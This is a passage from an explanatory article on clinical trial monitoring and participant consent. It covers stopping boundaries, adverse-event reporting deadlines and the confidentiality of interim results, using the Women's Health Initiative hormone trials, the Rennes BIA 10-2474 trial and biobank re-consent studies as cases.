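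| Look | Total heart attacks | Placebo | Drug | z | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 27 | 13 | 2.21 | 4.56 | 2.41 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 80 | 48 | 32 | 1.79 | 3.23 | 2.41 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 120 | 71 | 49 | 2.01 | 2.63 | 2.41 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 160 | 95 | 65 | 2.37 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 200 | – | – | – | 2.04 | 2.41 | 1.96 |

A board that used 1.96 throughout would stop the trial at the first look, when the drug group has had about half as many heart attacks as the placebo group. Stopping then would have exaggerated the benefit, because by the fourth look the reduction is only about a third. At the fourth look, z passes the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, and a board using that boundary would consider recommending that the trial stop. With either of the other two boundaries, the trial would continue to the fifth look.

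In this example, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is the same gap between the two groups at every look, about 29 heart attacks. In practice the gap has to be 30, because the totals are even. That means a split of 35 to 5 after 40 heart attacks, which would be extraordinary, and 115 to 85 after 200.

These boundaries assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, but boards sometimes need to meet early or add a meeting. **Alpha spending**, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, allows for this. Alpha is the maximum acceptable probability of a false alarm in the trial, here 5%. Before the trial, the statisticians choose a function that sets how much of alpha the board can use by the time a given share of the expected heart attacks has occurred. At each look, they calculate the boundary from the amount newly available.

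By the halfway point, a spending function that approximates the O'Brien-Fleming boundary allows about 0.6 of the 5 percentage points of false-positive risk to be used, and one that approximates Pocock's allows about 3.1. The board can add or move an interim analysis without raising the overall false-positive rate, as long as the results it has seen don't influence the timing.

### Less proof of harm than of benefit

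Now suppose the groups were reversed, with 27 of the first 40 heart attacks among people taking the drug. If the board used the O'Brien-Fleming boundary for harm too, it would keep the trial going unless the drug group had at least 35 of the 40, and that would be hard to justify to the participants.

As the FDA notes, trials therefore usually set a lower threshold for stopping because of harm. One simple option is to use 1.96 for harm at all five looks, so 2.21 would be enough at the first look. The board would then wrongly see harm in about 7% of trials of a drug that has no effect on heart attacks. If the drug was meant to prevent heart attacks, little is lost by abandoning it, whereas wrongly seeing a benefit could put a useless drug on the market.

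The argument is weaker if the harm is a side effect of a drug that works, because a false alarm could deprive patients of a useful treatment. The FDA accepts that a board may want firmer evidence of harm when a benefit seems to be emerging.

The board has to see the benefits as well as the harms to make that judgement. Suppose a trial of a blood thinner has had 12 serious bleeds in the drug group and 4 in the placebo group. A board that saw only those figures might recommend stopping. But if the drug group has also had 30 strokes and the placebo group 60, the participants on the drug are probably better off overall. The FDA therefore wants boards to have data on both benefits and harms.

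Some sponsors also have a separate safety team, which decides whether a possible harm needs to be reported to the FDA and the investigators. This team should not see the data on benefit. According to the FDA, a board may need stronger evidence to recommend stopping or substantially changing a trial than the safety team needs to report a harm. A harm can therefore be reportable well before the board would stop the trial over it. Neither threshold is based on whether participants would want to know about the harm.

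Boards generally treat the boundaries as guides. CTTI writes that the monitoring plan "serves as a guide for DMC recommendations" and that the charter should state whether the statistical rules are binding. A boundary usually covers a single outcome, but the board also has to consider deaths, side effects, the quality of the data and results from other trials. If the drug group also had more cancers at the fourth look in the heart attack trial, the members might reasonably recommend continuing to find out whether that was chance.

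It is safer to use this flexibility to continue a trial after z has passed the boundary for benefit than to stop for benefit before z reaches it, because only the second makes a false claim of benefit more likely.

Side effects require even more judgement because there are so many of them. If a board compares 40 unrelated side effects at the 5% level, it should expect about two false alarms each time it reviews the data, even if the drug causes none of them. The board can watch a few side effects more closely if the researchers name them in advance, as they did with breast cancer in the hormone trials. For the rest, the members have to consider whether the drug could plausibly cause the problem and whether the difference persists at the next meeting.

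### Harms a board can miss

Suppose the arthritis trial has 1,000 participants who all joined at the same time, half of them on placebo, and that 1% of people like them would have a serious bleed within two years without the drug. If the drug causes a bleed in another 2%, the risk rises to 3%. After a year, the board could expect seven or eight bleeds in the drug group and two or three in the placebo group. That gives a z of about 1.6, below even the ordinary threshold. So the woman's own board would probably not have found the 2% risk by the time the other trial reported it.

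A standard formula gives the approximate number of people a trial needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using one test at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks in the two groups, 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. For risks of 1% and 3%, the trial needs about 765 people in each group, so 500 are too few even at the end of the trial. It would need about 2,300 in each group to detect the extra 1% that the consent form listed, and about 23,500 to detect a harm that raises a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Sponsors usually choose the size of a trial to detect its main benefit, which may take far fewer people.

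A rare harm is easier to recognise if it hardly ever happens without a drug. The FDA's examples are agranulocytosis, a severe loss of white blood cells, and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. A single case may be enough to implicate the drug, but a trial may be too small to produce one. If a drug causes such a reaction in 1 in 1,000 people and 500 take it, there is a 61% chance that none of them will have it.

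The FDA suggests that boards overseeing closely related trials might share confidential interim data when an unexpected safety problem appears in one of them. If the boards of the two arthritis trials had done this, they might have recognised the bleeding risk sooner than either could have alone.

Enrolling more participants does not help a trial detect a harm that takes longer to develop than the trial lasts. A two-year trial cannot detect a cancer that appears after five years. Interim data cover even less time. If a trial recruits people evenly over two years and treats each of them for two years, then after the first year it has half its participants, who have been in the trial for six months on average. The board has data on only an eighth of the treatment time the trial will eventually cover, and none on what happens to anyone after a year of treatment.

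Stopping a trial early for benefit can also hide harm that takes time to appear, because people on placebo may then start taking the drug, leaving no comparison group. The FDA therefore advises boards and sponsors to consider whether they have enough safety data before they stop a trial for this reason.

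## How warnings reach participants, and why some are withheld

A monitoring board may meet only twice a year, but a single serious case is reported faster. The clinic tells the sponsor, and the sponsor tells the regulator. Most of these steps have deadlines, but there is no deadline for telling the participants.

### From one clinic to the others

Suppose a man in the arthritis trial, at a different clinic from the woman's, develops liver failure. Any medical problem during a trial is an adverse event, whatever its cause. It counts as serious if, for example, it kills the participant, threatens their life or puts them in hospital. In the US, the man's investigator has to tell the sponsor immediately, while EU Regulation 536/2014 allows up to 24 hours.

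The sponsor then judges whether the drug may have caused the liver failure and whether the failure was unexpected, meaning that it isn't listed in the investigator's brochure (the sponsor's summary of what is known about the drug). If both are true, the sponsor has to report the case quickly.

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator tells sponsor of a serious adverse event | Immediately | Within 24 hours |
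| Sponsor reports an unexpected reaction that was fatal or life-threatening | 7 days, to the FDA | 7 days, to the EU's safety database |
| Sponsor reports other serious, unexpected reactions | 15 days, to the FDA and all investigators | 15 days, to the EU's safety database |
| Ethics committee hears of the problem | "Promptly" | Depends on national law |
| Participants hear of it | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline |

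Both EU reporting periods and the American 7-day period start when the sponsor learns of the case. The American 15-day period starts only when the sponsor has determined that the information qualifies for a report. The 7-day report goes only to the FDA, so the woman's investigator may hear about the liver failure a week or more after the regulator does.

A serious bleed would be handled differently. The brochure already lists bleeding, so the sponsor doesn't have to send an urgent report about a single case. Under the US rules, it must still report a clinically important rise in the rate of a known reaction, as well as findings from other studies that suggest a significant risk. It would therefore have 15 days to report the result from the other arthritis trial. Not sending urgent reports about single cases makes sense for common side effects, because an investigator who got a notice about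 every bleed would learn very little from each one. But it also means that nobody can detect a rise in a known harm until someone adds up the cases.

Suppose the sponsor tells the FDA and the investigators about the doubled bleeding risk on day 15. Someone then has to draft a letter or addendum, and the ethics committee has to approve it. If the committee meets monthly and the woman visits her clinic every three months, she could keep taking the drug for another four months before she is told, without anyone missing a deadline.

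Researchers in the US and the EU may act against an immediate hazard without waiting for the usual approval, so they could phone participants that day and tell them to stop their pills. In the EU, the sponsor then has seven days to notify the authorities. The law leaves researchers to decide when a hazard is serious enough to warrant such a call.

The deadlines still protect participants indirectly, since a regulator that is notified within a week can suspend the trial. They do less for a participant who might prefer to leave a trial that should continue.

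### Why interim results stay confidential

The reports to regulators and investigators mostly concern individual cases and risks already established. The comparison between treatment groups normally stays with the board and the statistician who prepares its reports. *Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility* (Fleming, Sharples and colleagues, 2008) argues that it should stay there until the trial has met its main objectives, whether the results concern benefit or harm.

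They argue partly that early comparisons are often wrong. The VALUE trial compared two blood pressure drugs, valsartan and amlodipine, in about 15,000 people. At an interim analysis in 2000, 178 people on valsartan had died and 141 on amlodipine, a difference of about 25%. The rough formula used earlier for heart attacks gives a z of 2.07, which would pass an ordinary significance test. By the end of 2003, 841 people on valsartan had died and 818 on amlodipine, a difference of 2%, and fewer people on valsartan had developed diabetes. A participant who left in 2000 because of the deaths would have been reacting mostly to chance.

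Interim results are also withheld because people act on them, which can keep a trial from giving a reliable answer. At one hospital, researchers testing radiation before surgery for rectal cancer routinely showed interim data to the participating doctors. Survival looked no better with radiation, enrolment dwindled, and the trial ended after 125 patients. Other researchers then had to run another trial to get a reliable answer. In a trial of the kidney cancer drug sorafenib, early data showed that the drug slowed tumour growth. Once those data were released, patients in the control group could switch to sorafenib, which made the final comparison of survival impossible to interpret.

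According to *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, a guideline for reporting trials whose design can change along the way, disclosure has compromised some of these trials so badly that regulators questioned their conclusions.

Most of this evidence is individual cases that Fleming and colleagues chose to illustrate a position they already held. One of them is less convincing in hindsight. In three trials of keyhole surgery for colon cancer, investigators published short-term results, such as time in hospital, before they knew whether the cancer would return more often. One group said it owed this information to patients who were considering enrolment. Keyhole surgery then spread outside the trials, which Fleming and colleagues treat as a sign that surgeons had prejudged the answer. Later follow-up found similar survival after both operations, so patients who chose keyhole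 surgery for its easier recovery do not seem to have been worse off, although the surgeons couldn't have known that at the time.

The argument about unreliable data is probably the stronger one, since it applies even if everybody behaves perfectly. But it weakens with time, because a gap that has lasted through several analyses, or that another trial has also found, is much less likely to be due to chance than the gap in VALUE in 2000.

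### Whether participants agreed not to know

A participant might object that the results are about her. If the board sees more bleeding in one group, she would want to know, and her decision to stay is less informed if she isn't told. Some critics even call withholding the results a form of deception.

The usual reply is that a participant accepted not being told interim results when she joined the trial. Her consent form can explain that a board will compare the groups and withhold the results until the evidence is strong enough. If she knows that, she has no reason to take silence as a sign that the groups look equal. She accepts not knowing which pill she is taking for similar reasons. She is also no worse off than a patient outside the trial, whose doctor has no interim results either.

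This argument is stronger for signs of benefit than for signs of harm. If the arthritis drug looks promising, a woman on placebo usually can't get it elsewhere, so the information would be of little use to her. If the drug looks harmful, knowing that would let her stop taking her pill that day. Patients outside the trial don't know either, but that is less reassuring when somebody in her own trial does.

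A consent form may ask a participant to accept confidential monitoring and also promise to tell her about any significant new findings. She could reasonably read that promise as covering an emerging harm. The researchers could avoid this conflict by telling her at the start that the monitoring board may see early signs of harm and wait for firmer evidence before warning her. That would make the agreement more honest, though she would still be agreeing without knowing what the harm might be.

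People want this kind of information, but they may misread it. *Closing the loop* reports a survey of about 146 people after a trial of two skin antiseptics. Of these, 82% wanted to know which antiseptic they had received. Although 97% found the summary of the results easy to understand, only 38% picked the correct interpretation. These were final results, and interim results are harder to interpret.

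In October 2024, the New York Times reported on a disputed trial in which volunteers agreed not to learn their genetic test results. The trial tested lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Eisai. People with a certain genetic profile were more prone to bleeding or swelling in the brain if they took the drug. Eisai told volunteers that it would test their genes but keep the results secret. According to the newspaper, 274 people joined without learning that they were at especially high risk. Two of the high-risk volunteers died, and more than 100 others had bleeding or swelling, most of it mild.

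The reasons for keeping interim results confidential hardly apply to these volunteers' genetic results, because a volunteer's own genes don't show which group is doing better and the risk was already known. The usual reply, that Eisai did nothing wrong because the volunteers had agreed not to see their results, is therefore weaker here. A different reason for discretion was that the same profile makes Alzheimer's itself more likely, and some people would rather not find that out. But Eisai could have let each volunteer choose. Ordinary patients can now learn their results, because the US label for the approved drug tells doctors to test for the profile before treatment and discuss the risk.

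### What trial professionals would share

Confidentiality is less settled than the guidelines suggest, even among researchers. In *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board*, Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and Thabane (2017) searched four databases, two textbooks and the websites of regulators and other bodies for statements about sharing interim results with anyone outside the board. Of the 162 relevant texts they found, 71 favoured complete confidentiality, 73 favoured confidentiality with exceptions, and 18 supported sharing. The exceptions included concerns about patients' safety and threats to the trial's completion.

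Most of the texts are weak evidence about what works, because 129 of them give opinions and only six report surveys. The surveys are still informative about practice. One from 2001–2002 covered the policies of major funders, regulators and similar organisations. All 17 that answered the question about access to interim data allowed someone outside the board to see it, and seven allowed everyone except the participants to see it.

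In a 2011 survey, all 40 statisticians thought the sponsor should not see interim results. So did 78% of the lead investigators, but only 63% of the community members of ethics committees, whose role is partly to represent people like the participants.

The team behind the review also ran its own survey, which Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and colleagues (2018) report in *Survey of professional views on sharing interim results*. In 2015 they invited about 3,136 members of two professional societies for people who work on trials. Only 371 responded (12%), and 202 completed the questionnaire. It asked about four figures that a board might share:

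| Interim figure | Should share | Should not share |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate in both groups combined | 64% | 36% |
| Event rate in the control group | 37% | 63% |
| Chance of a positive result if the current trend continues | 36% | 64% |
| Chance of a positive result if the original assumptions hold | 39% | 61% |

Borg Debono and colleagues advise against sharing even the combined rate, although it doesn't separate the groups. Suppose 8% of all participants have had a heart attack, and earlier studies suggest that 10% of people on placebo should have had one by now. If the groups are the same size, anyone can work out that the rate on the drug is probably about 6%. That estimate could be wrong, since the placebo rate is a guess, but participants might change their behaviour anyway.

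The response rate was so low that the percentages may not represent the profession, and most respondents who reported their training were statisticians. In a further analysis, *Exploring factors associated with views on sharing* (Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2018) found that people who had worked on more than 15 industry-sponsored trials were more likely to oppose sharing the control group's rate. The paper calls this analysis exploratory because so many answers were missing.

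The survey's design matters more to the woman in the arthritis trial than its results, because the survey did not list participants among the people who should see a figure. Respondents could tick the sponsor, the steering committee, the investigators or the funder, and participants came up only when respondents wrote them in under "other".

### The warnings of 2000 and 2001

The Women's Health Initiative is the best-known trial whose board warned participants about interim results and let the study continue. Its consent form, *HRT For Women Who Either Do or Do Not Have a Uterus* (1998), stated that out of every 1,000 women who took the combined hormones, 5 to 10 fewer might have heart attacks, 8 fewer might break a hip, and 4 to 8 more might get breast cancer.

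The trial's main statistical test was poorly suited to finding early harm to the heart. Its designers expected the hormones to work slowly, so they gave heart attacks a weight that rose steadily from zero on the first day to full value after three years. A heart attack at six months therefore counted one-sixth as much as one in the fourth year. Anderson and colleagues explain that the board also asked for unweighted figures after another trial reported early heart problems in August 1998.

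By early 2000, the combined-hormone trial's unweighted comparisons for heart disease, stroke and clots in the lungs had all passed the ordinary threshold for significance. None had reached its much stricter stopping boundary. Only the global index had crossed its boundary. This index counted women who had had any of eight outcomes, including heart disease, a broken hip and death from other causes. Under the monitoring plan, crossing that boundary mattered only if one of the individual diseases had also crossed its own.

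The plan gave the board no reason to stop the trial and had no rule about when to inform participants, but the board still recommended a warning. According to California Healthline, Jacques Rossouw, the trial's director, said he felt "morally obligated" to tell the women.

The letter of spring 2000 went to women in both hormone trials and linked the extra heart attacks, strokes and blood clots to the first two years on hormones. *Update won't stop Women's Health Initiative* (2000) quotes the next part: "Over time, these differences seem to get smaller and may even disappear." The investigators added that women in the trials had had fewer such events than the general population would. The Canadian journal CMAJ reported that fewer than 1% of women had had these problems.

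The comparison with the general population was true but could easily mislead, because the trials had enrolled mostly healthy women, who would be expected to have fewer heart attacks with or without hormones. Participants needed to know whether the pills raised their risk, which only the comparison with placebo could show.

The statement that the differences might disappear was a fair guess in 2000, but it held up only partly. The combined-hormone trial later published its results by year:

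| Year in the trial | Heart disease, hormones | Heart disease, placebo | Stroke, hormones | Stroke, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 23 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 36 | 30 | 27 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 30 | 16 |
| 4 | 25 | 24 | 25 | 14 |
| 5 | 23 | 9 | 16 | 8 |

The extra heart disease faded in the third and fourth years, then came back in the fifth. Stroke rates showed no difference in the first year but a persistent one afterwards. Of the three problems in the letter, only clots showed a statistically significant decline in risk over time.

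The letter's timing also limited its use. Recruitment had ended in 1998, and by the spring of 2000 the average woman had been in the trial for about three years. Because the investigators associated the risk with the first two years, she might have concluded that the danger had passed, although the risk of stroke, at least, continued.

The differences persisted, and the women received a second warning in the spring of 2001. Like the first, it explained that the trial was continuing because the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain.

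### The stop in 2002

The trial ended because of an increase in breast cancer among women taking hormones. In the first two years, fewer women had developed it on hormones than on placebo, but in the fourth and fifth years, 74 women on hormones developed it, compared with 34 on placebo. An analysis in early April 2002 found that the weighted z-statistic for breast cancer had reached −3.19, past the −2.32 boundary for harm. The global index also indicated harm, so the results met both conditions for considering stopping the trial.

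The board's next meeting was about eight weeks away. The statisticians informed a project officer at the sponsor, the NHLBI, and ran another analysis with two more months of data. The result was slightly weaker (−2.92) but still past the boundary. On 31 May the board unanimously recommended stopping, and the institute's director, who was at the meeting, accepted. Letters telling the women to stop their pills began to arrive on 8 July, according to *Early end for HRT clinical trial*, from Fred Hutch, the Seattle research centre that coordinated the study. A medical journal published the results online two days later.

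The women therefore kept taking their pills for 38 days after the board had decided they should stop, and for about three months after the statisticians first saw the boundary crossed. The extra analysis was a reasonable precaution against a false alarm. The wait from 31 May to July is harder to explain, unless the aim was to coordinate the letters with publication. At the rate of harm the trial found, taking the pills for those 38 days would have caused only one or two extra serious events among the 8,506 women assigned to hormones, but there was no scientific reason to keep the result from them after the board's decision.

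*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported an average follow-up of 5.2 years. The hazard ratio in the table compares how often an event occurred in the two groups over time. A value of 1.29 means the event occurred about 29% more often among women taking hormones.

| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Hormones, cases per 10,000 women a year | Placebo, cases per 10,000 women a year | Difference |
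|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 37 | 30 | +7 |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | 29 | 21 | +8 |
| Clot in the lungs | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) | 16 | 8 | +8 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 38 | 30 | +8 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Any event in the global index | 1.15 (1.03–1.28) | 170 | 151 | +19 |

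Deaths were almost equal across groups. The intervals also aren't adjusted for the board's repeated looks at the data. That adjustment widens the heart disease interval to 0.85–1.97, which is consistent with no effect but not with the 22% reduction the trial was designed to detect.

Over the whole trial, 164 women on hormones (about 19 per 1,000) and 122 on placebo (about 15 per 1,000) developed heart disease. The consent form had suggested 5 to 10 fewer heart attacks per 1,000, but the trial found about 4 more.

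The Women's Health Initiative's *WHI HRT Update* (2002), sent with the June letter, gave the women these figures in plain language: for every 10,000 women taking hormones for a year, 7 more would be expected to have heart attacks and 8 more to have breast cancer.

The Women's Health Initiative's findings are still in use. After the FDA announced changes to hormone therapy labels in November 2025, *News from the WHI Study* (2025) noted that no later trial of similar size had changed the known balance of risks and benefits for hormones taken by mouth.

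### Warning people without stopping the trial

The letters show that a board can warn participants about interim results without ruining the trial. The researchers continued for two more years, kept the groups blinded and got an answer. They lost track of only 3.5% of the women. But they had two advantages that many trials lack: recruitment was over, so the news couldn't deter new participants, and the funder was a public institute, which had no share price to protect.

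The warnings may have weakened the trial by leading some women to stop taking their study pills. By 2002, 42% of the women on hormones and 38% of those on placebo had stopped at some point, more than the designers had expected. When women stop taking hormones, the two groups become more alike and the trial underestimates the harm. In an analysis that left out events more than six months after a woman stopped taking her pills regularly, the hazard ratio for heart disease rose from 1.29 to 1.51.

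It isn't clear how many women dropped out because of the letters. California Healthline's *Federal Researchers End Estrogen HRT Study One Year Early*, which summarises newspaper reports, states that about half the women in the separate estrogen-alone trial dropped out after the risk of stroke emerged and they had the chance to leave in 2000 and 2001. The warnings may explain this, but the combined-hormone trial had lost more women than expected from early on, before anyone sent a letter. There was also no similar group that went without a warning to compare them with.

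A board that writes to 27,000 participants can't assume that only they will read the warning. The New York Times covered the first one within days, so doctors, rival researchers and women outside the trial also heard about the interim results. Expected publicity may be one reason why the board gave no figures.

The letter gave no figures, though, so it was of limited help to a woman deciding whether to stay. In the first year, the extra risk of heart disease was about 2 in 1,000. Some women might have accepted that for the sake of the research, and others might have stopped because they had joined to protect their hearts, but they had only the word "small" to judge the risk by. The investigators could perhaps have given a rough range, such as "fewer than 5 extra cases per 1,000 women a year", and explained that it might change. That would have revealed slightly more about the interim results,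 but the letter had already revealed which group was doing worse.

By late 2003, strokes in the estrogen-alone trial were 41% more common on estrogen than on placebo, just short of the stopping boundary. The board was split between stopping the pills and continuing them while sending participants a very clear letter about the risks and benefits. The institute asked a separate committee to review the results and then ended the trial in February 2004. According to California Healthline, NIH's reason was that healthy volunteers should not have to face a higher risk of stroke for the sake of research.

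The combined-hormone trial had found the same 41% increase by 2002, and its participants had kept taking their pills after two warnings about strokes. By 2004, however, estrogen no longer had a realistic chance of preventing heart disease. The warning letters were easier to defend while the trial might still have found a benefit that made up for the strokes.

### The Rennes trial

Researchers in Rennes had one night in January 2016 to decide what to tell participants, while the hormone board had months. The French company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug from the Portuguese firm Bial, in healthy volunteers. Eight men in one group, six on the drug and two on placebo, began daily doses on 6 January. One of the six went to hospital on the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, and the next morning staff gave the other men in the group their sixth dose.

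Biotrial suspended dosing later that day. The first man's condition had deteriorated badly, and he died on 17 January. Several of the others developed neurological symptoms. Nobody can be sure whether missing the sixth dose would have prevented those symptoms, since the men had already taken five.

The French government asked its social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, to investigate. IGAS found that Biotrial had not checked properly on the man's condition before giving the other volunteers their next dose, and had not told them about his hospitalisation, so they had no chance to confirm, knowing this, that they wanted to continue. It also criticised both companies for waiting until 14 January to notify the French drug regulator. Biotrial rejected the criticism and maintained that the seriousness of his condition was not yet known when staff gave out the morning doses.

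The notification on 14 January came four days after the man went to hospital, which would have met a 7-day deadline for reporting a life-threatening reaction. IGAS still considered it late, because French law required the companies to report new safety facts without delay. Even a 24-hour limit would have been too slow for men due another dose the next morning.

None of the reasons for keeping interim results confidential applied to the volunteers either. Without comparing the groups or revealing who was on placebo, staff could have told them that a man in their group had gone to hospital overnight and that the doctors didn't yet know why. In the hormone trials, one heart attack meant very little because heart disease is common in older women. When a healthy man suddenly developed a neurological illness just after taking an experimental drug, the drug was much more likely to be the cause.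 If Biotrial didn't know how ill he was, it could have phoned the hospital and held back the morning dose until it found out.

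## What people decide when they are asked again

The volunteers in Rennes never got the chance to decide whether to carry on. When researchers do ask participants again, most of those who answer say yes. But nearly all the figures come from biobanks and long-running health studies, where researchers asked people about a new use of their data or blood, not about taking more of a drug.

### How many people agree

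Wallace and colleagues looked for re-consent exercises in early 2013 and found too few comparable ones for a systematic analysis, so they described each one separately. Most were opt-in, so participants had to say yes. One was opt-out, so those who did nothing stayed in.

| Study | What changed | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Changes in Thought, US | Genetic data would go into a national research database | Opt-in | 1,159 of 1,340 agreed (86%), 152 declined, 29 were ineligible |
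| HUNT 2, Norway | Genetic research on stored blood | Opt-out | 1,185 of 61,426 withdrew (1.9%) |
| MONICA, international | Academic and commercial genetic research on stored blood | Opt-in | 93% agreed to academic use, 91% to commercial use |
| Cognitive Function and Ageing Study, UK | The original consent had not properly explained how researchers used samples and data | Opt-in | 197 of 224 agreed (88%) |
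| Prostate cancer genome project, UK | Research on any disease, not only cancer | Opt-in | 77 of 79 agreed at one site, 269 of 313 (86%) at another |

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. The 88% in the ageing study leaves out people the researchers couldn't approach, and some people answered on a participant's behalf. MONICA, which studied heart disease, lost 13% of its members during re-consent, mostly because they refused or didn't reply, so its 93% agreement rate is probably a share of those who answered.

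Even a successful round of re-consent shrinks a study. Adult Changes in Thought, which follows older people to study dementia, lost 14% of its participants in one round. If it lost the same share in every round, fewer than two-thirds would remain after three rounds and fewer than half after five. The losses would probably slow, because the people most likely to refuse would leave first.

### Refusal, silence and lost addresses

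A study can lose participants because they object, never get round to replying or can't be found. Cote, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)*, counted these groups separately. The researchers wanted to add genetic data from three finished lung cancer studies in Detroit to this national database. Some participants had not heard from them for ten years.

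Staff posted each person a four-page consent form and a prepaid envelope, then phoned those who hadn't returned the form after a month. In a sample of their call logs, they made 8.6 calls for every consent obtained. The exercise cost about $48 per person they tried to reach, close to the $50 that Adult Changes in Thought had spent.

The last two columns below show who would remain under each rule, given the same answers.

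| What happened | People | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the form | 775 | Stays | Stays |
| Said yes by phone but never returned the form | 252 | Lost | Stays |
| Staff could not find them | 678 | Lost | Stays |
| Too ill to answer | 30 | Lost | Stays |
| Refused | 98 | Lost | Lost |
| **Total remaining, of 1,833** | | **775 (42%)** | **1,735 (95%)** |

Only 98 people refused, but the opt-in rule excluded 1,058. An opt-out rule would have kept nearly everyone, including 678 people who may never have seen the letter. It might also have kept some of the 98, because opt-out doesn't usually involve a phone call, and a person who says no to a caller might not bother to write a refusal.

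Among participants who gave a definite answer, about 11% refused in Detroit and 12% in Adult Changes in Thought. In HUNT 2, where people stayed in unless they wrote back to withdraw, 1.9% withdrew. Norwegians may be keener on genetic research, but some of those who didn't write back would probably have refused if asked directly. A later genetic study that used the samples, *Depression and anxiety in relation to catechol-O-methyltransferase Val158Met genotype*, nevertheless reports that over 98% "accepted" the request, although most of them simply didn't object.

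The 1.9% is also an unreliable count of refusals. *If you give them your little finger* (Ursin, Ytterhus and colleagues, 2020) reports that most of those who withdrew gave new blood when HUNT recruited again in 2006–2008. There are strong signs that they had misunderstood the letter, which asked people to reply only if they wanted to leave.

Opt-in results also vary widely. The review *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* covers 13 opt-in studies on reusing health records, all of which counted silence as refusal. Overall, 84% of the people approached agreed, but rates in individual studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%. Some of this range probably reflects how well the researchers reached people, since attitudes to research are unlikely to differ that much from place to place.

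### Who goes missing

Losing people matters more if those who remain differ from those who left, because the results may then no longer describe the original group, a problem called selection bias. In Detroit, staff found 72% of the white participants they looked for but only 56% of the Black participants. They also had more trouble finding men and people who had been under 50 when they joined.

Cote and colleagues found no significant racial difference in consent among the people they had located, but they compared only those who gave a definite answer. By their counts, 35% of the Black participants whom staff reached never gave one, compared with 14% of the white participants. Most of these people had said yes on the phone but not returned the form. Some may have been refusing politely, as the researchers suggest, while others told staff they had lost the form or accidentally thrown it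 away.

As a result, Black participants made up 54% of the people the researchers tried to reach but 40% of those who consented. This gap may partly reflect differences between the three studies, one of which had enrolled only African Americans. The database ended up with proportionally less information about Black participants, although few had refused. An opt-out rule would have left the racial mix almost unchanged, but only by including people who might not have known they were in the database.

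The local ethics committee allowed the researchers to submit data from 627 participants who had died, without asking anyone. These participants made up 45% of everyone whose data could go into the database.

### Why most people say yes

People like to be asked, even when they intend to agree. In Adult Changes in Thought, 90% of those surveyed thought it important that the researchers had asked them. Forty percent would have found an opt-out letter unacceptable, and 67% would have objected to a notice that didn't ask for a decision. But the survey covered only people who had consented to the new use, so it doesn't show what those who refused thought.

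Others consider re-consent wasteful but still value being asked. Wallace and colleagues cite a survey of cancer patients in which 58% called re-consent a waste of time and money and 52% said it would make them feel respected and involved, so at least 10% must have thought both.

High agreement could mean that participants endorse the new use, that they trust whoever is asking, or that they say yes out of habit.

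People don't treat all changes alike, which is some evidence of real endorsement. *A qualitative study of participants’ views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* asked 24 members of the Generation Scotland biobank to imagine a similar biobank for heart research. When the interviewers described researchers checking its data against police records, 17 of the 24 wanted re-consent because of the risks they saw. Only four wanted re-consent for that reason when the study was about diet and school results.

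The interviewees also considered whether a new project still fitted the arrangement they had joined. Some had no objection to a company using the data, for example, but still expected the researchers to ask, because the original consent had ruled companies out. No scenario got the same response from everyone, so an ethics committee would struggle to list changes that always need re-consent. Most (21 of 24) stressed the need for a sound first consent, and suggested a menu of uses that people could accept or decline at the start.

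The evidence for trust is stronger. Of the 24, 22 remembered few details of what they had agreed to in Generation Scotland, but they were certain that the process had been sound, because otherwise they wouldn't have signed. In *Evaluating the Consent Preferences of UK Research Volunteers*, 58% would let the same researcher use their DNA again for the same disease without asking. That fell to 44% for a different disease and to 31% for a different researcher studying the same disease, so a change of researcher mattered more to them than a change of disease.

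Ursin and colleagues held focus groups in 2004 with people who had stayed in HUNT and people who had left. Both groups worried about commercial companies getting access to the biobank. Those who stayed were confident that HUNT would set the right limits, but those who left were not. One person who left had written to HUNT with questions and found the answers arrogant. These accounts may not be typical, because only eight of the 573 people invited who had left took part.

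Habit probably explains some of the agreement too. Generation Scotland had run its own re-consent exercise about sending data and samples abroad, and 11 of the 24 interviewees didn't remember it. The other 13 all said they had agreed, even though 37 of the 90 people invited to the interviews had refused. Either most of those who refused stayed away from the interviews, or some had forgotten refusing.

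Habit is a poor explanation for the answers in Detroit. In nearly half of the call logs that recorded a conversation, the participant had forgotten being in the study, so habit is unlikely to have led them to agree. Agreeing also took more effort than ignoring the form, which counted as a no. Politeness to a researcher in the room doesn't seem to matter much either. In Adult Changes in Thought, 9.6% of people refused when staff asked them at a visit, compared with about 12% of the rest.

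Trust therefore seems the best explanation of the three, at least for opt-in exercises. Habit and inertia matter more when silence counts as consent, or when clinic staff routinely hand people another form to sign, as in the hepatitis trials. Trusting a biobank can be a good reason to say yes, but a high rate of agreement then reflects the biobank's reputation as well as people's views of the new use, so another biobank can't assume it will get the same rate.

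### When the news is about a risk

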